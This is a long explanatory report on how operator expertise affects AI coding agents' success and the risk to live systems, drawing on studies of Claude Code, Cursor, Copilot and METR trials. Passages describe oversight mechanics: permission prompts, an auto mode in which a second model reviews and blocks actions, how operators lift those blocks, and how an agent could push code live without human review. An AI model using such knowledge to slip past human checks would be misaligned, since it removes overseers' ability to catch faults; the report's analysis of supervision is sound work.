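# Junior Operators and AI Coding Agents on Production Systems: Expertise, Supervision and the Evidence

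## AI coding agents, production systems and the people who direct them

An AI coding agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out a programming instruction over many steps. It reads files, edits code, runs commands and checks the results until it finishes or gets stuck. Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent are two examples. The operator is the person who instructs an agent and is responsible for accepting or rejecting its work. Software workers are the largest group of Claude Code users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which drew on about 400,000 sessions, found that managers, salespeople and lawyers were the fastest-growing groups outside software.

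An agent's mistakes do little harm while they stay on a developer's own copy of a program, because nobody else uses it. A production system is the live software and data that customers or staff depend on, such as the service that charges a card or the database that records who has paid. Companies put a series of steps between new code and the live system, and at most of those steps a person reads something or at least presses a button. Agents now do much of the work between the steps, and some of the people overseeing the steps are junior operators, meaning people early in a software career.

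### Three kinds of AI coding tool

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, sort AI coding tools by how much they do between one human decision and the next. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot brought into wide use in 2022, suggests code as the developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Synchronous agents, which spread from early 2025, carry out a written task across many files in the developer's editor or terminal while the developer watches, corrects and approves. Asynchronous agents work alone on an assigned task and then submit a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that a team reviews before it joins the main code.

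Copilot cloud agent is asynchronous. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that explores code, makes changes and runs tests in its own temporary environment, for at most 59 minutes a session. According to GitHub, an operator who starts the agent from a prompt can steer its work on a separate branch (a parallel copy of the code) before any pull request exists. Assigning it an item from the team's task list always produces a pull request. The boundary between the two kinds of agent is blurring, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way. In practice, the two ways of working differ in how large a task the operator hands over and how closely she watches.

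More autonomy has produced far more code and only somewhat more finished software. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each adopter of a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Using all three kinds of tool raised the number of commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180%, but the number of releases by only 30%. They put the loss down to the human work that remains, and their model of it is simple. At a stage where an agent produces the output, the useful output is

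$$e = \min(a, \phi h)$$

where $a$ is the amount the agent produces, $h$ is the human time spent on review, and $\phi$ is how much agent output one unit of review time can cover. If the agent writes ten times as much and the reviewer has the same hour, the extra code adds nothing. The model treats unreviewed output as worth zero, which is reasonable for a study of productivity. On a production system it can be worth less than zero, because unreviewed code can go live and do damage.

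### What agents can do at the end of 2026

The usual measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

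AI agents do worse when no automatic check can determine whether the work is good. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents inside OpenAI finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models).

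Those last figures are hard to reconcile with a horizon of a week, probably because the tasks differ. A long task with a checkable answer can be easier for an agent than a short one that depends on judgment or on knowledge of a particular system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a division of labour consistent with this, in which agents carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities and decide whether to deploy.

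### One change, from prompt to production

In an invented example, an online shop's payments service sends each card charge to an outside processor. Occasionally the processor is slow to answer, the service times out, and the customer sees an error. An operator takes on the job of reducing these errors, using a synchronous agent in her terminal. The job might take a developer an afternoon by hand, so it is well within what agents can do.

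An operator tells a coding agent to retry a charge up to three times if it times out, and to add tests. She has decided what the problem is, how to fix it and what will count as done, but she hasn't specified what a timeout means. It may mean that the charge never reached the payment processor, or that it went through and the reply was lost. If it went through, retrying charges the customer twice, unless every attempt carries the same reference number so that the processor can recognise the repeat.

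The agent finds the code that sends charges, writes a loop that repeats them, adds a column to the payments database to count attempts, writes tests, runs them, fixes an error and runs them again. In the sessions that Anthropic studied, each prompt led to about ten such actions on average, and people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Handling the reference number looks like a decision about how to do the task. Unless the operator raises it, the agent will probably make that decision, well or badly, without her noticing.

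The agent asks for permission before some actions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows the request that appears before a test run. It gives the command and a short description, and the operator can approve it, approve all commands of that form, switch to "auto mode", or refuse. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the operator's place. Anthropic's *permission modes* lists this as the starting mode for interactive sessions in current versions. The operator therefore also decides whether to see most of these requests, perhaps by leaving the default setting unchanged.

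Approval requests are one means of human oversight, which is a person's ability to understand, check, correct and stop an AI system's actions. They can also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. An operator who has approved thirty harmless commands may well approve the next one without reading it.

The agent's permissions are separate from people's approval of a change. They are the actions that its credentials (the passwords and keys it works with) allow on a system. Somebody, often an administrator who has never heard of this change, decided earlier whether those credentials give access to the live payments database. Claude Code adds its own rules, which the program enforces whatever the model attempts, but Anthropic warns that a rule against one command does not catch the same command in a different form. In auto mode, the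 reviewing model also blocks certain actions by default, including production deployments, database migrations (changes to a database's structure) and the merging of a pull request that no human has approved. Anthropic explains that the operator can lift some of these blocks by naming the action and its specifics in a message. This requirement protects the shop only to the extent that she understands the action she names.

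The tests pass, but they run against a stand-in for the processor that only accepts or refuses charges. They don't cover the case where the processor accepts a charge and then does not respond. The operator decides whether passing tests are enough evidence and whether to read the changed lines herself. Then she has the agent save the change as a commit, which the team can later reverse, and open a pull request.

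The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author inspects a proposed change. A colleague reads the pull request and decides whether to approve it, ask for changes or reject it. When an agent has written the code, it is less obvious who the author is, and an operator who approved the agent's work could claim to be the independent reviewer. Copilot's rules prevent this. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the developer who asked for the pull request cannot approve it. GitHub also tells users to review and test the agent's work before merging it into the main code.

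Deployment puts the merged code on the machines that serve customers. Someone decides when to deploy and how widely. How widely the code is deployed determines the blast radius, which is how much of a system and how many users a faulty change can affect. The shop could send one payment in a hundred through the new code for a day, or send all of them through it at once. Some companies have automated deployment so that any change that reaches the main branch goes live within minutes, which makes the decision to merge also the decision to deploy. Claude Code's auto mode allows an agent to push changes to a repository's main branch by default, although the repository's own protections can still block them. In a company with automatic deployment and no such protections, the agent could put a change into production without any colleague looking at it first.

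Suppose the new code charges forty customers twice in its first hour. Someone has to notice, which may take a while because the team is watching the error rate, and it has fallen. Someone then decides on a rollback, which restores the previous version of the code and can take minutes. The rollback doesn't return the money or remove the new column from the database. Issuing refunds requires a person who can tell a duplicate charge from a real second purchase.

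The agent followed the instruction competently, but the change was still unsafe. At least three people (the operator, the reviewer and whoever chose the size of the rollout) had a chance to catch or contain the fault. With an asynchronous agent, the operator would have had fewer chances, because she might have seen nothing between writing the task and receiving the finished pull request.

### Four things that "experienced" can mean

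Whether an experienced operator would have caught the double charge depends on the kind of experience. Years in the job are the easiest kind to count, and employers' titles mostly follow them. Coding proficiency, the ability to read and write code oneself, would help an operator see exactly what the new loop does. Domain expertise is knowledge of the problem, which here means knowing that a timed-out charge may have gone through. Familiarity with the codebase is knowledge of this shop's own software, such as whether another program already retries failed charges every night.

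A person can have any of these without the others. An engineer who joined the shop last week after fifteen years in video games would be senior by title and read code fluently. But she would be a novice on this task if she had never had reason to learn what a payment timeout means, which is possible because retrying after a timeout is often harmless in games. A bookkeeper who matches the shop's card statements to orders every month would have seen duplicate charges and would ask about them at once, though he could not read the code change. A developer who has spent all eight months of her first job on the payments service might be the only one of the three who knows about the nightly program.

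Anthropic's study also measures expertise by task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust rates as a beginner at Rust. However, its ratings do not separate all four kinds of experience, because its example of an expert request shows deep knowledge of both the codebase and the technical setting. "Junior" usually refers only to years of experience. A company rule that a senior must approve a junior's changes therefore sorts people by years, the one kind of experience that would not by itself have exposed the fault in the payments change.

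Does an operator's expertise change how often an agent delivers what the operator wanted, and does it change the risk to live systems? Evidence on the first question does not settle the second. The payments change would count as a success in most records of an agent's work because its tests passed and its pull request was merged. The harm would appear only later, in customers' card statements. Its size would depend on the operator, but also on the agent's permissions, the reviewer and the blast radius, which a junior operator rarely sets.

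## How operator expertise changes what a coding agent achieves

Operators who understand the problem they are working on get a coding agent to finish the job more often than operators who don't. The main evidence is Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which drew on the sessions of about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Experts reached a confirmed success about twice as often as novices, and people with intermediate expertise had most of that advantage. A background in software made much less difference. These results cover only what happened during the sessions, because Anthropic had no data on what the code did afterwards.

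### How Anthropic rated expertise and success

To protect privacy, the researchers had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and did not read any themselves. The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user worded her directions, what she asked the agent to verify, and who corrected whom more often. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because she specifies exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case that it mishandles at month-end.

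The model also classified whether the user had succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or had no clear goal, and Anthropic dropped the 7.7% of sessions without a clear goal. Separately, the model checked for hard evidence of success, such as a commit that matched the work, passing tests, or the user confirming that the result was right. "Verified success" means that the model classified the session as successful and found at least one piece of hard evidence. Many successful sessions end without such evidence, so a low rate of verified success doesn't mean that most sessions failed.

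Anthropic then compared sessions matched on type of work, estimated value, month, subject and whether the user had a software job. In the results below, "trouble" means strong evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing. An "abandoned" session is a troubled one that failed without the agent writing any code.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
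|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Novices failed outright in about 23% of sessions, compared with 8 or 9% for users at intermediate level and above. When a session hit trouble, experts turned it into a verified success almost four times as often as novices. Anthropic cautions that experts hit trouble less often and probably on harder problems, since experts' troubled sessions had about twice the estimated value of novices'. But harder problems should make recovery less likely, so the experts' advantage on equally hard problems may be larger than these figures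 suggest.

Abandonment is bad for productivity, but on a live system it's often the safer outcome. A novice who gives up before the agent has written any code leaves the payments code unchanged. It's more worrying when a novice gets a result that looks finished but isn't, and Anthropic's categories can't distinguish that from a real success.

### Precise instructions and timely corrections

Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while a typical expert prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in the work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 40% more actions, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

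A long run of actions, such as twelve in a row, could mean that the operator specified the job well, or that she let the agent decide what the job was. People usually made most of the planning decisions and the agent most of the execution decisions, but sessions varied widely. The agent took about 16 actions per prompt when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept over 80% of the execution decisions.

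Anthropic's data can't separate the effect of an instruction from the effect of the person who wrote it. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *RealSWE* by keeping the task fixed and changing only the request. Of 718 opening requests that real users had sent to coding agents, 88% contained little beyond the problem itself (for example, that a server crashes on empty input), compared with only 7% of requests in two standard benchmarks. The researchers then took 381 benchmark tasks, where tests determine whether the agent has solved the problem, and cut the requests down to realistic form. The success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with drops of about nine points on bug fixes and under four on new features.

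Only some of the missing information affected success. Stating the desired behaviour raised success on bug fixes by about eight points, and explaining why the user wanted a new feature raised success on those tasks by up to seven. Steps to reproduce a bug and details of the software environment made no measurable difference, and whether the tone was casual or formal made little difference. Only about 5% of real requests included the information that helped.

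An instruction to charge the card exactly once per order, whatever the processor replies, would have helped with the payments change. Writing it requires no programming skill, but the operator has to know that a double charge is possible. This probably explains much of why knowledge of the problem matters more than coding proficiency in Anthropic's results.

It may also explain why most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate. Someone with a working knowledge of payments can write that sentence. A specialist could add more, but the agent could work out some of the extra detail from the code, as it apparently could with the reproduction steps. Anthropic similarly concludes that competence in a domain captures most of the benefit and mastery adds a little. Experts also have less room to improve, since 91% of intermediate sessions already achieve at least partial success. Deep knowledge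 might still matter a great deal after the session, because a developer who knows about the nightly program that retries failed charges could prevent an incident that wouldn't show up in any measure of task completion.

Agents often lack this kind of local knowledge. Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the main barrier was the agent's lack of tacit knowledge, the things developers know about a project but have not written down. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that supplying this knowledge improved success, and that developers who split the task into parts did better than those who handed it over whole. However, the study had only 19 participants and each chose their own method, so the developers who split their tasks may simply have been more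 skilled.

An operator can also supply what is missing after the agent has started. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work in half of all turns, while the agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the agent meticulously.

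The bare opening requests that Kim and colleagues analysed come from the same dataset, so these developers seem to begin vaguely and become precise once they see what the agent is doing. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports a similar finding by Stanford researchers in general Claude conversations, where people often got better results by seeing where the model had misunderstood them and clarifying. *RealSWE* did not allow this kind of follow-up, so it probably overstates how much a terse opening hurts the results of an expert who is watching. A novice who can't recognise when the agent has gone wrong can't correct it in this way.

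### Why lawyers and managers come close to software engineers

In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software group on verified success, and managers were slightly above it. Anthropic had the model infer occupations from clues such as file names and legal documents, which worked in about 70% of sessions.

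A coding background matters less when the agent makes most of the decisions about code. People outside software also tend to bring problems from their own work. For example, a lawyer who wants a script to flag missing clauses in contracts knows what a missing clause looks like and can check the output against contracts she has read.

The figures show that people outside software finish the programming tasks they choose almost as often as software workers finish theirs, but not that a lawyer could safely change the payments service. The lawyer's script may run only on her own computer, while an engineer's change may go into a service with thousands of customers, and the comparison counts both equally as code-producing sessions. Lawyers who use a coding agent at all are probably also unusually comfortable with computers.

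The managers' lead may come partly from the measurement. An explicit confirmation from the user counts as hard evidence, and managers may be more likely to tell the agent that they got what they asked for. Anthropic raises this possibility, along with the possibility that skill at managing people carries over to directing agents.

### How far to trust the ratings

The study's biggest weakness is that a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. If the agent misreads a good instruction and spends an hour going the wrong way, the user may sound confused by the end, and the model may rate her a novice because the session failed. A cleaner test would rate expertise from the first prompt alone, before anything had gone well or badly.

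The definitions of the expertise and success ratings also overlap. Asking the agent to verify the right things raises a user's expertise rating, and the passing tests that result count as hard evidence of success. This overlap must explain some of the gap in verified success, but it can't explain all of it, because novices still trail by about 14 points on partial success, which requires no hard evidence.

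Anthropic's validation results don't establish how well the model recognises expertise. In more than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code, automatic logs confirmed that code had changed. This shows that the model can recognise a coding session, which is much easier than recognising an expert. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on "the majority of sessions". That could mean 55% or 95%, and both models can be wrong even when they agree. Human labels might not help much, since Anthropic thinks many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably.

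Anthropic describes a related problem in its guidance to outside researchers who use its transcript-analysis tool (*Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"*, 2026). If a question requires a judgment about every conversation, the model will give one even when it has little evidence. A transcript in which an expert types only "fix the tests", for example, contains very little evidence of expertise.

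The success ratings have some outside support. Baumann and colleagues also used a model to score sessions, and it gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100. When two people scored a sample of 100 sessions, 88 received an average score of at least 50. So a model doesn't seem to give much higher scores than people do overall, although the two may still disagree on particular sessions. There is no comparable check on Anthropic's expertise ratings.

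Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits commercially from the finding that professionals in any field can use it successfully. It also published the poor results for novices, which are less favourable to its business. METR may provide an independent check. It is analysing about 250,000 Claude Code conversations but had not finished in August 2026. However, METR is mainly studying how much time agents save, and its sample excludes Team and Enterprise accounts, where much of the work on company systems presumably happens.

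Anthropic's study leaves out automated use, in which a program calls the agent or a user sends a single prompt with no conversation. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. Nobody corrects the agent partway through such a run, so the quality of the first instruction probably matters more. The benefit of expertise could be larger in automated use, or smaller if most automated jobs are routine.

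The lack of any data after the session is more serious for production systems. Anthropic doesn't know whether anyone used the code or threw it away. A deployment session counts as successful if the deployment went through and the transcript ended well, regardless of what happened to the service afterwards. The share of sessions spent operating software (including deploying, configuring and monitoring it) grew from 14% to 21% over the seven months.

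### Years of experience and accepted code

Anthropic's ratings also leave out years of experience. Suproteem Sarkar, an assistant professor at the University of Chicago, had that information for Cursor users. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* describes data on 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations, starting around when Cursor released its agent in November 2024.

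Sarkar estimated the effect on output by comparing 24 organisations that already used Cursor with 8 that did not. After the agent became the default, the organisations already using Cursor merged 39% more changes per week relative to the trend in the other group. The share of merged changes that teams later reverted did not change significantly over six months. Schulz reports in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, which Cursor published, that the rate of bug fixes fell slightly and the average size of a merged change stayed about the same.

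This is moderately reassuring about quality, but 32 organisations is a small sample for detecting a change in something as infrequent as reverts. If the revert rate stays constant, 39% more merges also means 39% more reverts. The comparison is between organisations, so it can't show whether junior developers' changes fared worse than those of senior developers.

Sarkar found that developers with more work experience accepted the agent's edits slightly more often. An increase of one standard deviation in experience, or 6.6 years, was associated with an acceptance rate about 6% higher relative to the average. If the average developer accepted 50 edits out of 100, one with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53. The difference remained after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority.

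Experienced developers' higher acceptance could mean that they direct the agent better and so get more code worth accepting, or that they check less. Schulz suggests that they may manage the agent's context better, choose better-defined tasks, or feel more confident in their ability to evaluate code. Greater confidence could fit either explanation, since it may or may not be justified.

Some of Sarkar's other results suggest that experienced developers direct agents better. Developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send a planning message before asking for code for each additional standard deviation of experience, and people who planned first accepted more of the agent's work. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), most of the experienced developers surveyed also said that software quality was a priority when they used agents.

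But designers also accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, though they are unlikely to be better at judging code. They may have mostly asked for visual changes that they could check on screen, or they may have been unable to see what was wrong.

In the public sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, users kept 65% of what the agent produced when it wrote at least 99% of the committed code, a practice often called vibe coding, compared with 56% when people and agent wrote the code together. Here too, the researchers could not tell whether the output was better or users scrutinized it less. But the vibe-coded changes introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line, so weaker scrutiny is probably at least part of the explanation.

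Given Sarkar's planning results, better direction is the more plausible explanation for experienced developers' higher acceptance rates. But acceptance is a poor measure of whether code is safe to run, and revert rates by years of experience would be much more informative.

Autocomplete showed the reverse pattern, with junior developers more likely to accept its suggestions. MIT Sloan likewise reports larger productivity gains for less experienced developers from a coding assistant that three companies introduced. This is probably because autocomplete helps with the next few lines after the developer has decided what to write. Junior developers are more likely to need that help, while senior developers often have a particular line in mind and reject anything else. An agent, however, needs a description of the whole task before it starts, and writing one draws on knowledge of the organisation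 and its code. Evidence from autocomplete assistants is therefore a poor guide to how juniors will do with agents.

### Whether stronger models reduce the value of expertise

Expertise would matter less if a model could infer everything an expert would have told it. Anthropic names a decline in the returns to expertise as something to look for in later data. Over its seven months of sessions, software workers and others both succeeded more often, and the five-point gap between them stayed the same. But that gap is between occupations, and Anthropic's report gives no month-by-month trend for novices and experts. Its data also ends in April 2026, before the strongest current models came out.

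Among the seven models that Kim and colleagues tested, greater ability did not make up for a sparse instruction. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best on the original requests, lost 8 points when the requests became realistic, and MiniMax M3, the weakest, lost 4. However, none of the seven is among the best models at the end of 2026, so these results are only a hint of how those models would do.

People also attempt harder tasks as models improve. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a later study that Sarkar worked on with Cursor, covering 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Messages for low-complexity tasks rose by 22% and those for high-complexity tasks by 68%, and most of the growth in complex work came in the last six weeks. If operators keep moving to harder tasks, expertise could stay valuable even as it stops mattering for easy ones. This is a guess,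 because Melas-Kyriazi gives no breakdown by experience.

Practice with the tool may also matter, separately from knowledge of the problem. PPC Land reports that experienced Claude users succeeded more often in Anthropic's March Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), and that the gap persisted after controls for task type, model, country and use case. Some of the gap could be selection, since people who get poor results tend to stop using a product. If practice does help, a junior operator could close part of the gap in months.

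The clearest evidence that better tools make a well-prepared prompt matter less comes from statistical programming. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave six models 40 tasks, sometimes with a related code example in the prompt. The models succeeded 84% of the time as chatbots that wrote code once, and 97% of the time as agents that could run and revise their code. The example made less difference for the agents.

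The agents removed almost all the loud failures, in which the script crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which the script runs and returns a wrong number. Most of the remaining failures were therefore silent. An operator with no expertise can see that a script has crashed, but she has to know what the right answer should look like to notice a wrong number or a second charge on a customer's card.

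## Whether AI tools widen or narrow the gap between junior and senior developers

Amplification is the claim that AI widens the gap between skilled and less skilled operators by helping the skilled more, and levelling is the claim that it narrows the gap by helping the less skilled more. Experts finish more work than novices with a coding agent, but they also finish more without one, so researchers have to compare each group's work with AI to the same group's work without it. Anthropic's Claude Code study has no such comparison, and the Cursor study makes one only between whole organisations.

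Studies that compare junior and senior developers disagree about who gains more from AI tools. In company trials of an autocomplete tool, juniors seem to have gained more. In GitHub data through the end of 2024, only senior developers clearly gained. When Microsoft rolled out agents in early 2026, the least and most experienced engineers gained more than those in the middle.

### What counts as a wider gap

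Suppose a junior developer completes 10 tasks a month and a senior completes 20. With AI, the junior completes 14 and the senior 25. The absolute gap has grown from 10 tasks to 11, but the ratio has fallen from 2.0 to about 1.8. The same result could therefore be called amplification or levelling, depending on which measure is used.

Let $J$ and $S$ be the junior's and the senior's output without AI, and let $j$ and $s$ be their proportional gains from it. The gap with AI is then

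$$S(1+s) - J(1+j) = (S - J) + (sS - jJ)$$

Let $J$ and $S$ be the junior's and senior's output without AI tools, and $j$ and $s$ their proportional gains from using them. The absolute gap widens when $sS > jJ$, or equivalently when $s/j > J/S$. The ratio of senior to junior output rises only when $s > j$, which is a stricter condition because the senior starts with more output. The two measures therefore disagree when $s/j$ is between $J/S$ and 1. In the example, $J/S$ is 0.5 and the junior gains 40% while the senior gains 25%, so $s/j$ is 0.625 and the absolute gap widens even though the ratio falls.

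The right measure depends on the decision. A company with only one AI licence gains more by giving it to the senior, who would add five tasks, than to the junior, who would add four. But if the company gives both of them AI and is choosing whom to hire next, a senior is now worth 1.8 juniors, down from two.

Either way, amplification holds only if the gain rises with experience by enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. A statistically significant gain for seniors and a non-significant one for juniors does not show this, because the juniors' true gain could be just as large but harder to measure.

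### The autocomplete trials of 2022 and 2023

The best-known evidence that AI tools narrow the gap comes from three randomised trials of GitHub Copilot when it was still an autocomplete tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses these trials, which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran on 4,867 developers in total. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%.

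In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up, and the company sent reminders. Because many developers ignored the tool, Cui and colleagues compared the average output of everyone who had received an offer with that of everyone who had not. They then divided the difference by the share of people the offer had persuaded to use Copilot, which gave the effect on those people. For example, if an offer raises average output by 4% and persuades 40% of people to use the tool, the effect on those people is about 10%.

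Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Junior developers there, defined by job level, completed 40% more pull requests with Copilot, and senior developers 7% more. Results by tenure were similar, with gains of 39% below the median (somewhere between two and four years) and 13% above it. With gains of 40% and 7%, the absolute gap would widen only if seniors had been completing almost six times as many pull requests as juniors. The estimates therefore probably point to a narrower gap in pull requests, in both relative and absolute terms.

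But these differences were not statistically significant. If Copilot helped both groups equally, a difference as large as the one between job levels would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The result also depends on which output is measured. Juniors made 21% more commits and seniors 16% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With those gains, the absolute gap in commits would widen if seniors had already been making at least 1.3 times as many as juniors.

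A second analysis compares developers by whether they were offered Copilot, without scaling for who took it up. Here the differences between juniors and seniors are significant, with pull requests up 13% for juniors and down 8% for seniors. Cui and colleagues warn that this comparison mixes the tool's effect with differences in uptake, and juniors did adopt Copilot more often. Low uptake can shrink a gain towards zero but can't turn it into a loss. The seniors' negative figure may be noise, or they may have lost time to something else, such as reviewing the juniors' extra pull requests.

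The trials contain only indirect evidence on code quality. The researchers never had access to the code, as Demirer explains in Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a slightly larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to compile the program) that succeeded fell by 17%. Pull requests at Accenture change clients' live code, as Cui and colleagues note in their appendix, so an increase in failed builds is more worrying there than it would be on an internal project.

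Research on other kinds of work also suggests that AI narrows the gap. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a study of customer-support staff in which AI raised productivity by about 14% on average and by 34% for novices. It also notes that every study in the literature it reviews tested autocomplete or a chatbot, and none separated agents from conversational tools. The trials at the three companies therefore tested technology that is now outdated, but they remain the only ones of this size that randomly gave an AI coding tool to both juniors and seniors.

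### Seniors gained on GitHub while newcomers did not

The main evidence that AI tools widen the gap is observational. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) tracked 160,097 developers who contributed Python code to open-source projects on GitHub from 2019 to 2024. The researchers had no record of who used AI, so they trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code.

The researchers trained the classifier on functions (self-contained blocks of code) written by humans and by AI. The human-written functions mostly dated from 2018, before capable AI models existed. To produce AI-written functions that did the same jobs, the researchers had one language model describe each human-written function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about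 96% of the time. By its estimate, AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States at the end of 2024. The estimated share was 37% for developers who had just joined GitHub and 27% for the most experienced.

To estimate what AI did for output, the researchers compared each of about 100,000 American developers with herself at other times. In outline, the model is

$$y_{it} = \beta A_{it} + \alpha_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

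where $y_{it}$ measures developer $i$'s commits in quarter $t$, $A_{it}$ is the share of her code that AI wrote, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains unexplained. The term $\alpha_i$ is a fixed effect for the developer, which absorbs anything about her that stays constant, such as talent. The term $\tau_t$ does the same for anything that affects everyone in a given quarter. What is left, $\beta$, shows whether a developer commits more than usual in quarters when she uses more AI than usual.

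Going from no AI use to the American average of 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits overall. Senior developers accounted for all of this increase, with a gain of 6.2%, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain. Seniors also used more software libraries that were new to them. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that seniors interpret AI-written code faster and spot its mistakes sooner, but they did not test this.

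Fixed effects don't control for things that change over time for an individual developer. Someone who starts a new project in the spring might commit more and also use more AI, because AI is good at setting up new projects, and the model would count the whole increase in commits as an effect of AI. In an earlier version of the paper, Daniotti and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that the design was not optimised for identifying causal effects. They did run a useful check on the years before AI coding tools existed, when any code the classifier labelled as AI-written had to be a mistake, and found that these false labels did not predict output.

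Classifier errors push the estimated gains towards zero, perhaps more so for newcomers, who probably publish less code. A share estimated from ten functions a quarter is much noisier than one estimated from two hundred. Part of the juniors' missing gain could therefore be a measurement problem. The study also counts commits without assessing code quality, which Daniotti and colleagues leave to future research. An early-career developer who used AI to write better code in the same number of commits would show no gain, while a senior who split her work into smaller commits would appear more productive.

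The 2025 version predicted that AI would narrow the gap because newcomers used it more and so, other things equal, should have gained more. The prediction failed when the researchers estimated the gains separately by experience. High use among juniors is therefore weak evidence that they benefit.

### Experienced developers who slowed down

METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, which was mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

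The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. If people with this much experience can misjudge the effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points, a junior's report that an agent saves her time is also weak evidence that it does.

The trial had no junior participants, so it can't show whether AI narrows the gap, but its results suggest why experience might reduce the gain. Developers were slowed more on tasks they already knew well, and they reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. A newcomer to the same project would have had more to learn from the AI and would have lost less by waiting for it. Becker and colleagues caution that the study was too small for firm conclusions about any single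 cause.

This result is now out of date as a measure of how AI affects experienced developers. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. In February 2026, METR reported that AI had cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (with an uncertainty range from 38% faster to 9% slower) and by 4% for the new recruits (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both ranges include no effect.

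METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one never finished any task for which AI was forbidden. Other developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some participants ran several agents at once and could not easily say how long any one task had taken.

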